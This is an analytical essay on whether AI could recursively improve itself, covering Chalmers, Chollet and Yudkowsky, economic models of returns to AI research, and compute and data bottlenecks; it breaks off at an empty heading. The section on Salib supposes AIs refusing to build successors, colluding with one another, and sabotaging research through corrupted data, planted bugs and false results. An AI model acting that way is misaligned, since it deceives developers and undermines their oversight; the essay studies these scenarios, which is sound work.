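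That premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every system were 10% more intelligent than its maker, intelligence would increase 100-fold in 49 generations. The thesis is empirical, and Chalmers notes that it could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if each gain is smaller than the last, or if more intelligent systems aren't better designers. He supports it by pointing out that Alan Turing could help design a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. But Turing also had an unusual education and other people's mathematics to work from, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of intelligence.

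The thesis also depends on how we measure intelligence, since it could hold on one scale and fail on a logarithmic one. Chalmers therefore gives a version that does not need a single measure of intelligence. Let G be any ability that we can compare between systems, such as programming. Let G′(a) be the highest level of G in any system that a could create. G amplifies itself if people can create a system with more of it than they have, and if, among the systems that follow:

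G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b) whenever G(a) > G(b)

A system with twice the programming ability can create systems with at least twice the programming ability. Other abilities will grow only if they correlate with G or with the ability to build systems that have them.

This partly answers Fodor, who thought a rapid rise highly unlikely if intelligence was a collection of separate abilities. A single ability that can be used to improve itself would be enough to start the process. But anyone who relies on this answer has to show that the dangerous abilities would grow with that ability. If G is programming, hacking would plausibly grow with it, and social manipulation less plausibly.

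### A mind that does not understand itself

Humans have general intelligence, but nobody knows how to redesign a human brain to make it more intelligent. An AGI might likewise not know how to make itself more intelligent. Ted Chiang made a related argument in the essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*. Chiang suggested that a person with an IQ of 300 would have to work out how to raise someone's IQ from 300 to 350. Chiang also compared running an AI programmer a hundred times faster for a year to locking an average person in a room for a century with a programming task.

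A blog reply, *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, points out that 50 IQ points is a large step, and that a teacher with an IQ of 300 might manage to produce a student with 301. Repeating this 50 times would give the same 50-point gain, but only if every step is possible, which Chiang doubted. The reply argues more persuasively that developers have improved AI mostly by using more computing power, without needing to understand the finished networks. People cannot improve themselves this way because they cannot attach a second brain.

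AI also differs from the brain in how it is made. Although nobody can read the billions of parameters in a trained model, much as nobody can read a brain, human engineers wrote the code that trains it and keep records of which experiments worked. Evolution left no such records for the brain. Researchers can also change one line of the training code, train a small model and measure the difference, whereas nobody can test a change on a copy of a person's brain. Human-level intelligence was enough to develop every leading model so far, even though the people leading the work did not understand their own brains. An AI that could do everything those people do could develop the next model in the same way.

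That conclusion applies only to an AI with the relevant skills. An AGI that matches skilled people at nearly all intellectual tasks can probably do AI research, since AI research is one of those tasks. A system with a perfect score on Hendrycks and colleagues' test might not be able to, because most well-educated adults can't. The emulated poet would first have to learn AI research, and would also need access to the code, the data and many computers. Conitzer's small model was poor mainly because the AI had so little computing power to train it.

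### One researcher or a whole community

An AI that matched one good researcher would at first add one researcher to a field that already has thousands. Those researchers also depend on much more than their own intelligence. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) distinguishes intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems using things such as technological artifacts. An AI might equal a researcher in intelligence but lack the laboratory, software and colleagues that make the researcher productive.

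Copying could make up much of the difference. Once developers have an AI that can do one researcher's job, they can run as many copies as their computers can handle and give each copy the same tools. But the copies would share blind spots. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that today's agents are instances of the same training and tend to converge on the same ideas without a source of variety.

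Salvaggio also doubts that success at programming and mathematics shows the other abilities that research needs, because a computer can check the answers to those tasks. He describes a 2026 study that gave AI agents research questions from papers that researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet published. The agents had to design experiments, run them and interpret the results, and the researchers then graded the work. The agents could do the engineering but were poor at deciding what evidence would answer the question and at abandoning an approach that had failed.

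This is a serious obstacle to a closed loop, which needs every skill that the research community now supplies. It is a much smaller obstacle to assisted research, because people can choose the questions and notice the failures while AI does the engineering. Assisted research can therefore begin with an AI that is worse overall than a good researcher. Successor design falls between the two, depending on how much of the existing training process the AI can reuse. So an AI can contribute to recursive self-improvement without being an AGI, and an AGI that matches one researcher may still need people to continue the process.

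### Chollet and Yudkowsky on environment and culture

In 2017 François Chollet argued in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that no mind could improve itself very far on its own. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered him point by point the same year in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute.

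Chollet began by denying that general intelligence exists. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems does better than chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the real world contains only some of the possible problems, and that most of them have patterns. His example is predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, a rule due to Laplace gives the probability of heads on the next toss as:

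(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives the probability of heads as 151/227, or about two-thirds. A rule that always answers 73% will do slightly better if the coin has that bias, but worse with most other coins, so Laplace's rule is more general. A person is more general still, because a person would also notice a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails. None of these methods helps with a perfectly random sequence, but we can still rank them by how many of the world's patterns they can learn, so the theorem is not a valid objection. Chollet's own later paper avoids the problem in a similar way, by measuring generality against the tasks that humans can handle.

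Chollet's argument about environment is harder to dismiss. He wrote that children who grow up without human culture never develop human intelligence, and that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had little use for the gift. If intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture, then improving the brain alone achieves little, just as speeding up one conveyor belt does not speed up a whole factory.

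Yudkowsky accepted that a mind needs experience, but denied that it necessarily needs a lot or must take decades to get it. The Go program AlphaGo Zero started with none of the knowledge that generations of players had built up, and surpassed all of them after three days of playing against itself. But in Go, as in chess, a program gets feedback at once, whereas an AI researcher may have to wait weeks for a large training run to finish. Language models now provide a better reply to Chollet, because they learn from a large share of what people have written and so start with much of the culture he thought they would lack. This supports his claim that intelligence depends on culture, but means that this dependence is no longer an obstacle.

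Chollet also argued that if intelligence were decisive, people with exceptionally high IQs would already have solved the great unsolved problems and taken over the world. Yudkowsky replied that all human brains have nearly the same design, and that no genius has had a brain 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than other people's. People have walked on the Moon, though even the smartest chimpanzee cannot build a rocket. So we can't infer from human variation where the limits of intelligence lie or how much a larger or faster mind would achieve, and Yudkowsky's reply doesn't settle the second question.

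Chollet and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about who does the inventing in AI research. Chollet held that civilization as a whole will create superhuman AI over a long period, and that no single AI will be able to create one greater than itself, "no more than any of us can". Yudkowsky answered that one program had already surpassed what civilization had achieved in Go. He added that groups of people combine their abilities badly. In Kasparov versus the World, the chess champion beat thousands of players who discussed their moves online with guidance from four chess masters. That example is less relevant to AI research, because a large group can run many experiments at once and publish the results, but can't divide up a single chess position in the same way.

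Neither Chollet nor Yudkowsky doubted that recursive self-improvement is possible in the broad sense, which includes assisted research. They disagreed about how fast it could become. Chollet thought that recursive improvement was already happening, because people use each generation of tools to build the next, robots help make better robots, and investors use their profits to make more profit. Yudkowsky accepted that these are all feedback loops, but pointed out that the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon is also one, and is far faster.

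### A threshold of self-reference

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang propose a different obstacle, which goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In the late 1940s, von Neumann asked why machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while living things produce offspring as complex as they are. He suggested that machines below a critical level of complexity can only build simpler machines, while those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves.

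Von Neumann's design for a machine above the threshold has a constructor, a copier, a controller and a blueprint of all three. The controller activates the copier, which duplicates the blueprint. The constructor then follows one copy to build a new machine, and the controller attaches the other copy to it. The machine uses the blueprint in two ways, as instructions and as text to copy without interpreting it. The blueprint therefore doesn't have to contain a picture of itself, which would have to contain another picture, and so on forever.

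Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea to self-improvement with the help of Kleene's second recursion theorem. Take any procedure f that turns one program into another and always finishes. The theorem states that there is some program e for which:

φ_e ≃ φ_f(e)

Here φ_e means whatever program e computes, so e behaves exactly like the transformed program f(e). In effect, e can use its own code. Zhang and colleagues choose an f that simulates a program for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result, and outputs a modified version of the program. The theorem then guarantees that some program does this to itself. The modified version can do the same, which gives a series of programs.

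They conjecture that a system can keep modifying itself recursively only if it starts with this ability to simulate and evaluate itself, which they call introspection. They find only "quasi-introspection" in current language models, which can monitor some of their own behaviour but have not shown full access to their own workings. This might explain why models that criticise and revise their own answers often stop improving after a few rounds, and why self-editing agents depend on tests that people wrote.

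The theorem establishes that introspective programs exist, but they don't have to be intelligent. A program that prints its own code can be one line long and has no intelligence. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a modification will be an improvement, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no general procedure can always determine whether it will be. They present the threshold as a conjecture about their formal model.

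The conjecture also covers a narrower process than the one most people worry about. It applies to a self-contained program that must be able to change every part of itself. A model that designs a successor can work from the training code and records of past experiments without simulating its own parameters, just as human researchers built the model without simulating their own brains. If true, the conjecture limits self-editing most. It may also matter for a closed loop, where no person is available to correct mistakes the AI can't detect in itself. But it gives little reason to doubt that AI can speed up research led by people.

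### Whether an AI would build its successor

The law professor Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AGI would probably decline to build a more intelligent successor even if it could. People have reason to fear an AI more capable than themselves, because its goals may conflict with theirs and they may be unable to stop it. A human-level AI would have the same reason to fear a more capable one. Salib means that an AI that pursues goals would act as if it were afraid, not that it would literally feel fear.

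The AI could avoid this problem by giving its successor the same goals, but that may be hard to do. Salib imagines an AI that was rewarded in training for making paper clips. It could train its successor with a copy of that reward, but if each is rewarded only for its own paper clips, they become rivals for the same metal. Even if they share a single reward, they may learn different goals, because an AI can learn a goal that merely coincided with the reward in training. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys, in places where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a place with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need. The first paper-clip AI might similarly learn the goal of bending metal, while its successor learns the goal of casting it. The first AI could not simply copy its goals into its successor, because they are scattered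 among billions of parameters that it can't interpret.

Whether an AI would refuse to build a more capable successor depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising the risk, improving AI, and aligning a successor (giving it the intended goals). Salib thinks these get harder in that order. Most people can understand the risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI would therefore see the danger before it could build a successor, and would wait until it had solved alignment. Salib predicts that progress will level off at about human level, "at least if the AIs have any say". If alignment turned out to be easy, an AI would have no reason to wait, but people could then align AI too.

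The AIs may have no say in whether they help improve AI, because developers decide what to train. Developers can order an AI to do the work or give it only one part, such as making a training program run faster. By Salvaggio's account, Anthropic reported in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code, so a model can contribute a great deal to its successor. This shows that developers can get the help without first building the kind of AI Salib describes, but it doesn't directly test his prediction, because current models may lack the stable long-term goals that his argument assumes. Salib excludes systems with no awareness of their own goals from his argument, and calls using them to improve AI a serious danger.

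An AI ordered to help build its successor might still sabotage the work. Salib suggests that AIs opposed to a successor could corrupt a research team's data, add bugs to its code or produce false results that lead to unproductive research. Developers might catch a bug that makes a program crash, but they would find it much harder to notice that an AI had steered them away from a promising idea.

Chalmers also considered that systems more intelligent than people might decline to create successors, either because their makers designed them that way or because the systems saw that creating successors was against their own interests. He thought a lack of motivation, in people or machines, was the factor most likely to prevent an intelligence explosion. But a single AI that strongly valued creating a more intelligent one might be enough to cause an explosion, if that AI came first and no other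 AI could stop it.

Competition makes restraint harder for people and AIs alike. When Chalmers discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that the government would not try to prevent such AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. Salib thinks AIs might cooperate better than people do, since they could show each other their code and there would be few of them at first. Even if they did cooperate, people could keep building new AIs that had not joined their agreement.

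The strength of this pressure depends on what each side wants. Some people at the event Conitzer attended described the choice to begin recursive self-improvement as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Others there rejected the comparison. Salib suggests that AI development may instead be a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Holding back is then stable if each side can trust the other or check what it is doing. A company has a reason to start even if its rivals wait when it expects to control the result, but not when it expects to lose control, so the pressure to race depends partly on how hard the competitors believe alignment to be.

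## Whether improvements would build on one another or run out

Once AI does research on AI, each discovery makes the researchers more productive but leaves fewer easy discoveries to make. Progress speeds up if the first effect is larger and slows if the second is. Economists have a simple model for comparing the two, but the data available for it are poor.

### The basic model

Suppose AI does all the research on AI software while the number of chips stays fixed. Software efficiency here means how much research the AI can do on those chips, so doubling it has the same effect as doubling the research staff. The returns to research, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of all research effort spent so far. If r is constant, then:

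A = E^r

- A is software efficiency, relative to its value at the start.
- E is all the research effort spent so far, relative to the total at the start.

For A to double, E must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last. But the AI is now twice as efficient and does that research twice as fast. Dividing by two gives:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

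If the first doubling takes 12 months, the model gives these results:

| r | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 40 months |
| 1.07 | 12, 11.5, 11, 10.5 | 8.2 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | over 1,000 years |

With r = 2, each doubling takes only 0.707 times as long as the one before, so if the first takes 12 months, an endless series of doublings would take 12 / (1 − 0.707), or about 41 months. With r = 1, the two effects cancel and progress stays exponential. With r = 0.5, AI keeps improving itself, but ever more slowly. The threshold between speeding up and slowing down is r = 1, but a value just above it makes little difference for years.

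Researchers working at the same time also duplicate some of each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a growth equation that allows for this. The dividing line is still r = 1, but the pace changes more gradually. If doubling the research staff raised their total output by only 41%, then with r = 2 the first three doublings would take 12, 10.1 and 8.5 months, and the whole series would take about 75 months instead of 41.

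No real process continues forever, so it also matters how much room there is for improvement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) tentatively estimates that a software explosion could increase efficiency 100,000-fold, or about 17 doublings, but notes that returns could diminish before then. If r stayed at 2, the full gain would take under 41 months. If r were 1, it would take about 17 years.

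### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from the years when people did nearly all the work. If software efficiency and research effort both grew steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) takes both to have roughly tripled each year, which makes r about 1.

Tadepalli's central estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. It combines efficiency growth of about 2.5 times a year with growth in laboratory staff of about 2.4 times a year. Most earlier estimates used the efficiency of training. Tadepalli relies mainly on the computing power needed to run a model that reaches a given score, because that determines how many AI researchers a company can run. The earlier estimates Tadepalli lists are by Eth and Davidson, Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and colleagues,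 and Ho and Whitfill:

| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |

At the lowest central value, successive doublings would take 12, 13.8 and 15.9 months, and at the highest they would take 12, 8.7 and 6.2 months. Even a single study can produce estimates both above and below 1, the value above which doublings speed up. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, cites Erdil and colleagues for a value of about 1.25 across several kinds of software, but their figure for chess alone is below 1.

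The ranges in the table understate the uncertainty, because researchers also disagree about how fast software has improved. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from a factor of 1.5 a year, for small training runs, to a factor of 10 a year, for the whole process of making a model. If research effort tripled each year, r would be between 0.37 and 2.1.

Research effort is just as hard to measure. Laboratories bought more chips while they hired more people, so dividing software progress by staff growth attributes to staff some discoveries that came partly from running more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grew about 3.3 times a year. If research effort had grown at that rate, Tadepalli's figure would fall from 1.07 to about 0.77. This matters for an explosion driven by software alone, in which the number of chips would stop growing.

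Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give more weight to the higher estimates. They cite Ho and Whitfill's central values of 1.2 to 1.9 and calculate that, if r stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. In the basic model, with r = 1.9 and a first doubling of 12 months, the same speed-up takes about 39 months. How long it takes therefore depends heavily on how fast software is improving when AI takes over the research.

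Judging from these figures, r is probably close to 1, but nobody knows whether it is above or below 1. The estimates are also all averages over past progress. If the best remaining ideas are much harder to find, r would fall, and an explosion already under way would slow down.

### When AI does only part of the research

The basic model starts when AI does all the research, and treats research effort as a single quantity. Tadepalli points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Adding more copies of a weak AI would not help if none of them could do the difficult part of the research.

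Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much it gets done on those tasks per unit of computing power. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster and faster, but research still has to wait for people to finish theirs. Improving capability alone spreads the same computing power over more tasks, so each gets less. A self-sustaining explosion needs returns above 1 on both capability and efficiency.

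Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. In the central case, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do. METR's horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software. This gives a capability return of 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22, so efficiency is the more likely constraint on an explosion.

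To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from the plausible ranges. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. Tadepalli notes that this is not a 49% probability of an explosion, because the ranges come from past data and the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training. The same exercise shows that the rate of efficiency progress would be the most useful thing to measure. Knowing its true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing everything else would remove 24%.

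Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether progress sustains itself today. On Epoch AI's general capability index, making software 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score by about 6.5 points. With r = 1, progress sustains itself only if those 6.5 points also multiply research effort by 2.7, or by about 15% per point. Their rough estimate, based on AI engineers' reports of their own productivity, is 9% per point since coding agents appeared. By that estimate, progress does not yet sustain itself, but they think the percentage has been rising.

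They also warn that progress might come in spurts. Suppose making a model requires two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduced the computing power for that process to zero, the total would only halve. Some components also have natural limits. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast.

AI might also improve quickly at designing algorithms but much less at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues expect that it would then also improve quickly at other tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as much of mathematics and programming. AI would probably get better at hacking too.

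### Why the time per generation matters

With r = 2, the basic model predicts infinite efficiency after 41 months. Hardly anyone expects that to happen, but a model that is wrong at the end may go wrong earlier too. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines where the infinity comes from. Most models use an equation of this form:

dA/dt = k × A^p

The left side is how fast the AI's ability, A, is rising, and k is a constant. If p = 1, growth is exponential. If p is even slightly above 1, growth is faster than exponential and A reaches infinity in a finite time. The basic model above has p = 2 − 1/r, so r = 2 gives p = 1.5.

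Ord shows that whether growth becomes infinite in finite time depends on the form of the equation. For example, if the level of AI, A, improves at a speed proportional to A × log(A), growth is faster than exponential but A is finite at every date. Such cases are rare when improvement is continuous, but they become normal once the model accounts for the fact that AI improves in steps.

A company has to design a model, train it and put it to work before the model can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time. He proves that ability can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the generation times add up to a finite total, however many generations there are, and the gains in ability add up without limit.

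In an early example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI doubles the speed of computers in two years, then again in one year, then in six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, so speed becomes infinite in the model. If the doublings instead take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, and so on (12 divided by the number of the doubling), each is still shorter than the last, but their total time grows without limit, so speed stays finite at every date.

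Suppose every generation takes six months, and the first multiplies ability by 2, the next by 4, then 8, then 16. Ability is about a thousand times higher after two years and two million times higher after three. This is much faster than exponential growth, but even larger gains would not make ability infinite, because only finitely many generations fit into any finite period.

Generation times are unlikely to get close to zero. In the r = 2 example, the twentieth doubling would take about 12 hours, but Chan and colleagues report that a large training run can take three months or more. One generation could contain several doublings, so long training runs do not rule out fast progress. Companies can also improve an existing model repeatedly without training a new one from scratch, or make training faster. An AI can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but Ord expects the gains from such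 changes to run out quickly if the model stays the same.

Ord thinks it plausible that growth would go through several phases. It would speed up while AI replaced slow human steps, settle into a much faster exponential once the generation time could fall no further, and level off near some ceiling. Someone watching the early phases could not tell how the growth would end. Ability could grow by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and continue that pattern forever without becoming infinite, though a forecaster might conclude from those months that it would.

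The absence of a true infinity is not very reassuring by itself, because for anyone trying to prepare, a millionfold gain in three years would change the world as much as an infinite one. Ord's result is more useful for showing what to measure, which is the shortest time a generation can take. If that is months, people have months between generations to examine what they have built.

### Computing power as a bottleneck

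AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If AI supplied a thousand times as much thinking but the number of chips stayed the same, most of those thinkers might spend their time waiting for experiments to run. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model this with two equations:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

F(K, L) = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

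- A is the quality of the algorithms, and θ is a constant.
- φ describes how the existing algorithms affect the search for new ones. If φ is below 1, a given percentage improvement gets harder to find as A rises.
- K is computing power for research, and L is research labour by people and AI.
- F is the effective research effort that K and L produce together, and γ is the weight on computing power.
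- λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace computing power.

Take σ = 0.5, equal weights, and λ = 1. The equation for F then simplifies to:

F = 2 / (1/K + 1/L)

If K and L both start at 1, F is 1. If AI raises L to 1,000 while K stays at 1, F becomes 2 / (1 + 0.001), or 1.998. A thousandfold rise in research labour has barely doubled the speed of progress, and no amount of further labour can take F past 2. The result is very different when labour can replace computing power more easily:

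| Increase in research labour | Speed-up if σ = 0.5 | Speed-up if σ = 1 | Speed-up if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| 1,000,000 times | 2.0 | 1,000 | 250,500 |

Whitfill and Wu find that when σ is above 1, an explosion requires φ + λ to be more than 1, which is the same condition as r > 1 in the basic model. When σ is below 1, a high r hardly matters, because an explosion requires φ itself to be more than 1. If φ were more than 1, a fixed number of human researchers would already be producing an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

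They estimated σ using data from four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. If companies responded by using much more computing power per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. The data suggest that companies did so, and the estimate of σ was 2.58.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version of the model. A discovery that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so researchers may need experiments close to the size of the best current models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive, even though computing power became cheaper. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra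 experiments.

The two estimates come from the same 27 yearly observations, and the data are weak. For instance, Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much computing power each company used for research. They assumed it was always one-third of the amount used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for the same company and year, in which final training runs used only 10% of the computing power for research and development and experiments used the other 90%. The assumption weakens the second version of the model most, because it sets the number of large experiments at the same level for every company in every year.

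Neither figure is enough to answer the question. Much depends on how well researchers can predict from small experiments what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales in some cases, and think that more research could improve these methods. Better methods would make each experiment more informative. In the example with σ = 0.5, a thousand times the labour makes progress twice as fast. If AI also made each unit of computing power ten times as informative, progress would be about 20 times as fast.

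### Thorstad's reasons to expect a slowdown

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes the hypothesis's claim that growth would then keep accelerating until machines are far beyond people. Many quantities grow very fast for a while and then stop. In 1960, researchers fitted a curve to world population growth and found that the population would become infinite in 2026, but it is now likely to level off at around 11 billion.

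Thorstad's first reason is that ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 new drug approvals in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish are caught first, so even a better angler is left with the harder ones. Chalmers's premise that design ability rises in proportion to intelligence would therefore have to hold over many rounds of improvement, even as ideas become harder to find. An example from Alan Turing's day, when easy discoveries were plentiful, cannot show that it would.

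The basic model already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, because r measures how much progress each doubling of effort produces. In the chip industry, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or about 21 times from 1971 to 2014. Research productivity fell 18-fold, so the industry needed about 18 times as much research each year to keep up that pace, which is just over four doublings of effort. If the total of all past research grew at the same rate, r was about 5, far above 1 even though ideas became much harder to find. There was no explosion because better chips did not automatically add more chip researchers. AI software may not have similar returns, but the chip industry shows that falling productivity alone does not rule out an explosion.

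Bottlenecks are a stronger objection. If a tenth of the work in a process can't go any faster, speeding up the rest can make the whole process at most ten times as fast. Thorstad argues that a sustained explosion requires people or AI to overcome every major bottleneck. Tadepalli's capability condition is a partial reply, since the tasks that only people can do may keep shrinking as a share of the work. But it doesn't apply to experiments, training runs or factories, which take time whoever runs them.

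Physical limits would affect the later stages of self-improvement more than the early ones. There is good reason to expect hardware growth to slow, because the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and chips overheat if they use too much energy. These limits are a weaker reason to expect a software explosion to stop early, because software can improve while running on existing chips. How far it could improve depends on how inefficient today's software is, and the 100,000-fold figure is only a guess.

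Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources used to produce it. Transistor counts rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, which found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

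Ord's work suggests a reply, because whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale. Chess strength is usually given as an Elo rating, which is logarithmic. Each gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so if a program's rating rises steadily, its odds rise exponentially. Neither scale is a better measure of intelligence. The basic model avoids this problem by counting how much research AI does per chip, but it predicts only a very large supply of research, which Ord describes as an explosion of labour. Thorstad can still ask why that would produce minds far beyond ours.

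Some defenders of the hypothesis respond by making a weaker claim. *Rebooting the Singularity*, which Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought co-wrote, separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and argues that the weak version is much easier to support and nearly as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a similar position. It considers the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could quickly change what AI models can do in ways that matter for safety.

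A simple calculation supports the weaker claim. If research effort has tripled every year, all past effort adds up to only about a year's work at today's rate. If AI then supplied 100 times today's effort for a year, with enough computing power to use it well, the total would become about 100 times larger. Even with r = 0.5, software efficiency would rise tenfold in that year, compared with about 1.4 times if effort had stayed at today's level. Progress would then slow, as Thorstad predicts, but only after a very large, sudden gain. His arguments are much stronger against growth that accelerates through many rounds than against a single burst like this, though a shortage of computing power could prevent either.

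### Data and training on a model's own output

Better algorithms still need data to learn from. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that, after 2028, the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also be unable to write useful examples for an AI that is better than they are. To keep improving, AI will have to produce much of its own training data.

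Training each model on text written by the previous one can cause model collapse, a gradual loss of accuracy and variety. A model's output slightly distorts what it learned, so the next model inherits those errors and adds its own. Rare material also disappears. Suppose one in a thousand of a model's training documents describes an unusual technique, and the model writes a thousand documents for its successor, each with the same one-in-a-thousand chance of describing it. There is a 37% chance that none of them does, and a successor trained only on those documents could not learn the technique.

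*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on systems that improve themselves. It found that training a model on its own output works when the answers can be checked, as in mathematics and programming, and degrades the model when they can't. Results were strongest with the most reliable checks, such as programs that verify proofs, and weakest when models judged themselves. One influential study found that language models mostly cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make their answers worse. In another, models that revised their own literary translations improved the style much more than the accuracy.

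An outside check helps because it adds information the model lacks. A model might write 100 solutions to a problem but be unable to identify the correct ones. Once a program has tested them and discarded the failures, the remaining solutions are better than the model's average output, and training on them can improve the model.

The check has to be more reliable as the problems get harder. Suppose a test accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. If the model is right 60% of the time, fewer than one in a hundred accepted answers will be wrong. If it is right only 1% of the time, about half will be wrong. A program that verifies formal proofs accepts practically no false ones, so it still works on problems that the model almost never solves. The tests that programmers write for ordinary code are much less reliable. Even a perfect check only removes errors and does not restore variety,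 since a model that solves every problem in the same way will pass.

AI research falls somewhere in between. Training a new model and scoring it provides an outside check, but this is slow and expensive for large models, and a higher test score may not mean that the model is better at anything else.

In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Davidson argues that AI researchers would soon find ways to learn from much less data. We know this is possible because a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, far less than self-driving cars needed. An AI that had quickly learned many digital skills would probably have found a general method of learning, and might then need only a little real-world data to confirm that the method works there too.

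Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, replies that some of the necessary data do not exist yet. AI research includes skills such as judging which ideas are promising and running an enormous computing cluster, and much of this knowledge is in people's heads. Even if every employee of a chip manufacturer wore a camera and described each task aloud, Reed expects that collecting enough data would take months and that the first attempt to use them would probably fail. He thinks such delays could lengthen a takeoff by several years.

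Davidson's comparison shows that learning from little data is possible, but not that AI researchers would quickly work out how. Reed's objection is strongest for skills that people learn through years of experience with slow feedback. It has less force for programming, mathematics and hacking, where an AI can generate its own practice problems and a computer can check many of the results. A shortage of data would therefore probably make progress uneven before stopping it, with AI still improving at whatever it can test and falling behind at everything else.

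## What has been measured of AI speeding up AI research

AI companies and outside researchers have begun to measure how much AI contributes to AI research. Their results bear on four claims of increasing strength: that AI writes code for AI research, that it completes whole research tasks, that research goes faster as a result, and that each generation of AI speeds up work on the next by more than the previous one did. Only the last is recursive self-improvement, and the others could all be true without it. If AI wrote all of a company's code but the researchers spent most of the day waiting for experiments to finish, research would hardly speed up. If AI doubled the pace of research but never raised it further, research would be faster without any recursive self-improvement.

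### How much of the code AI writes

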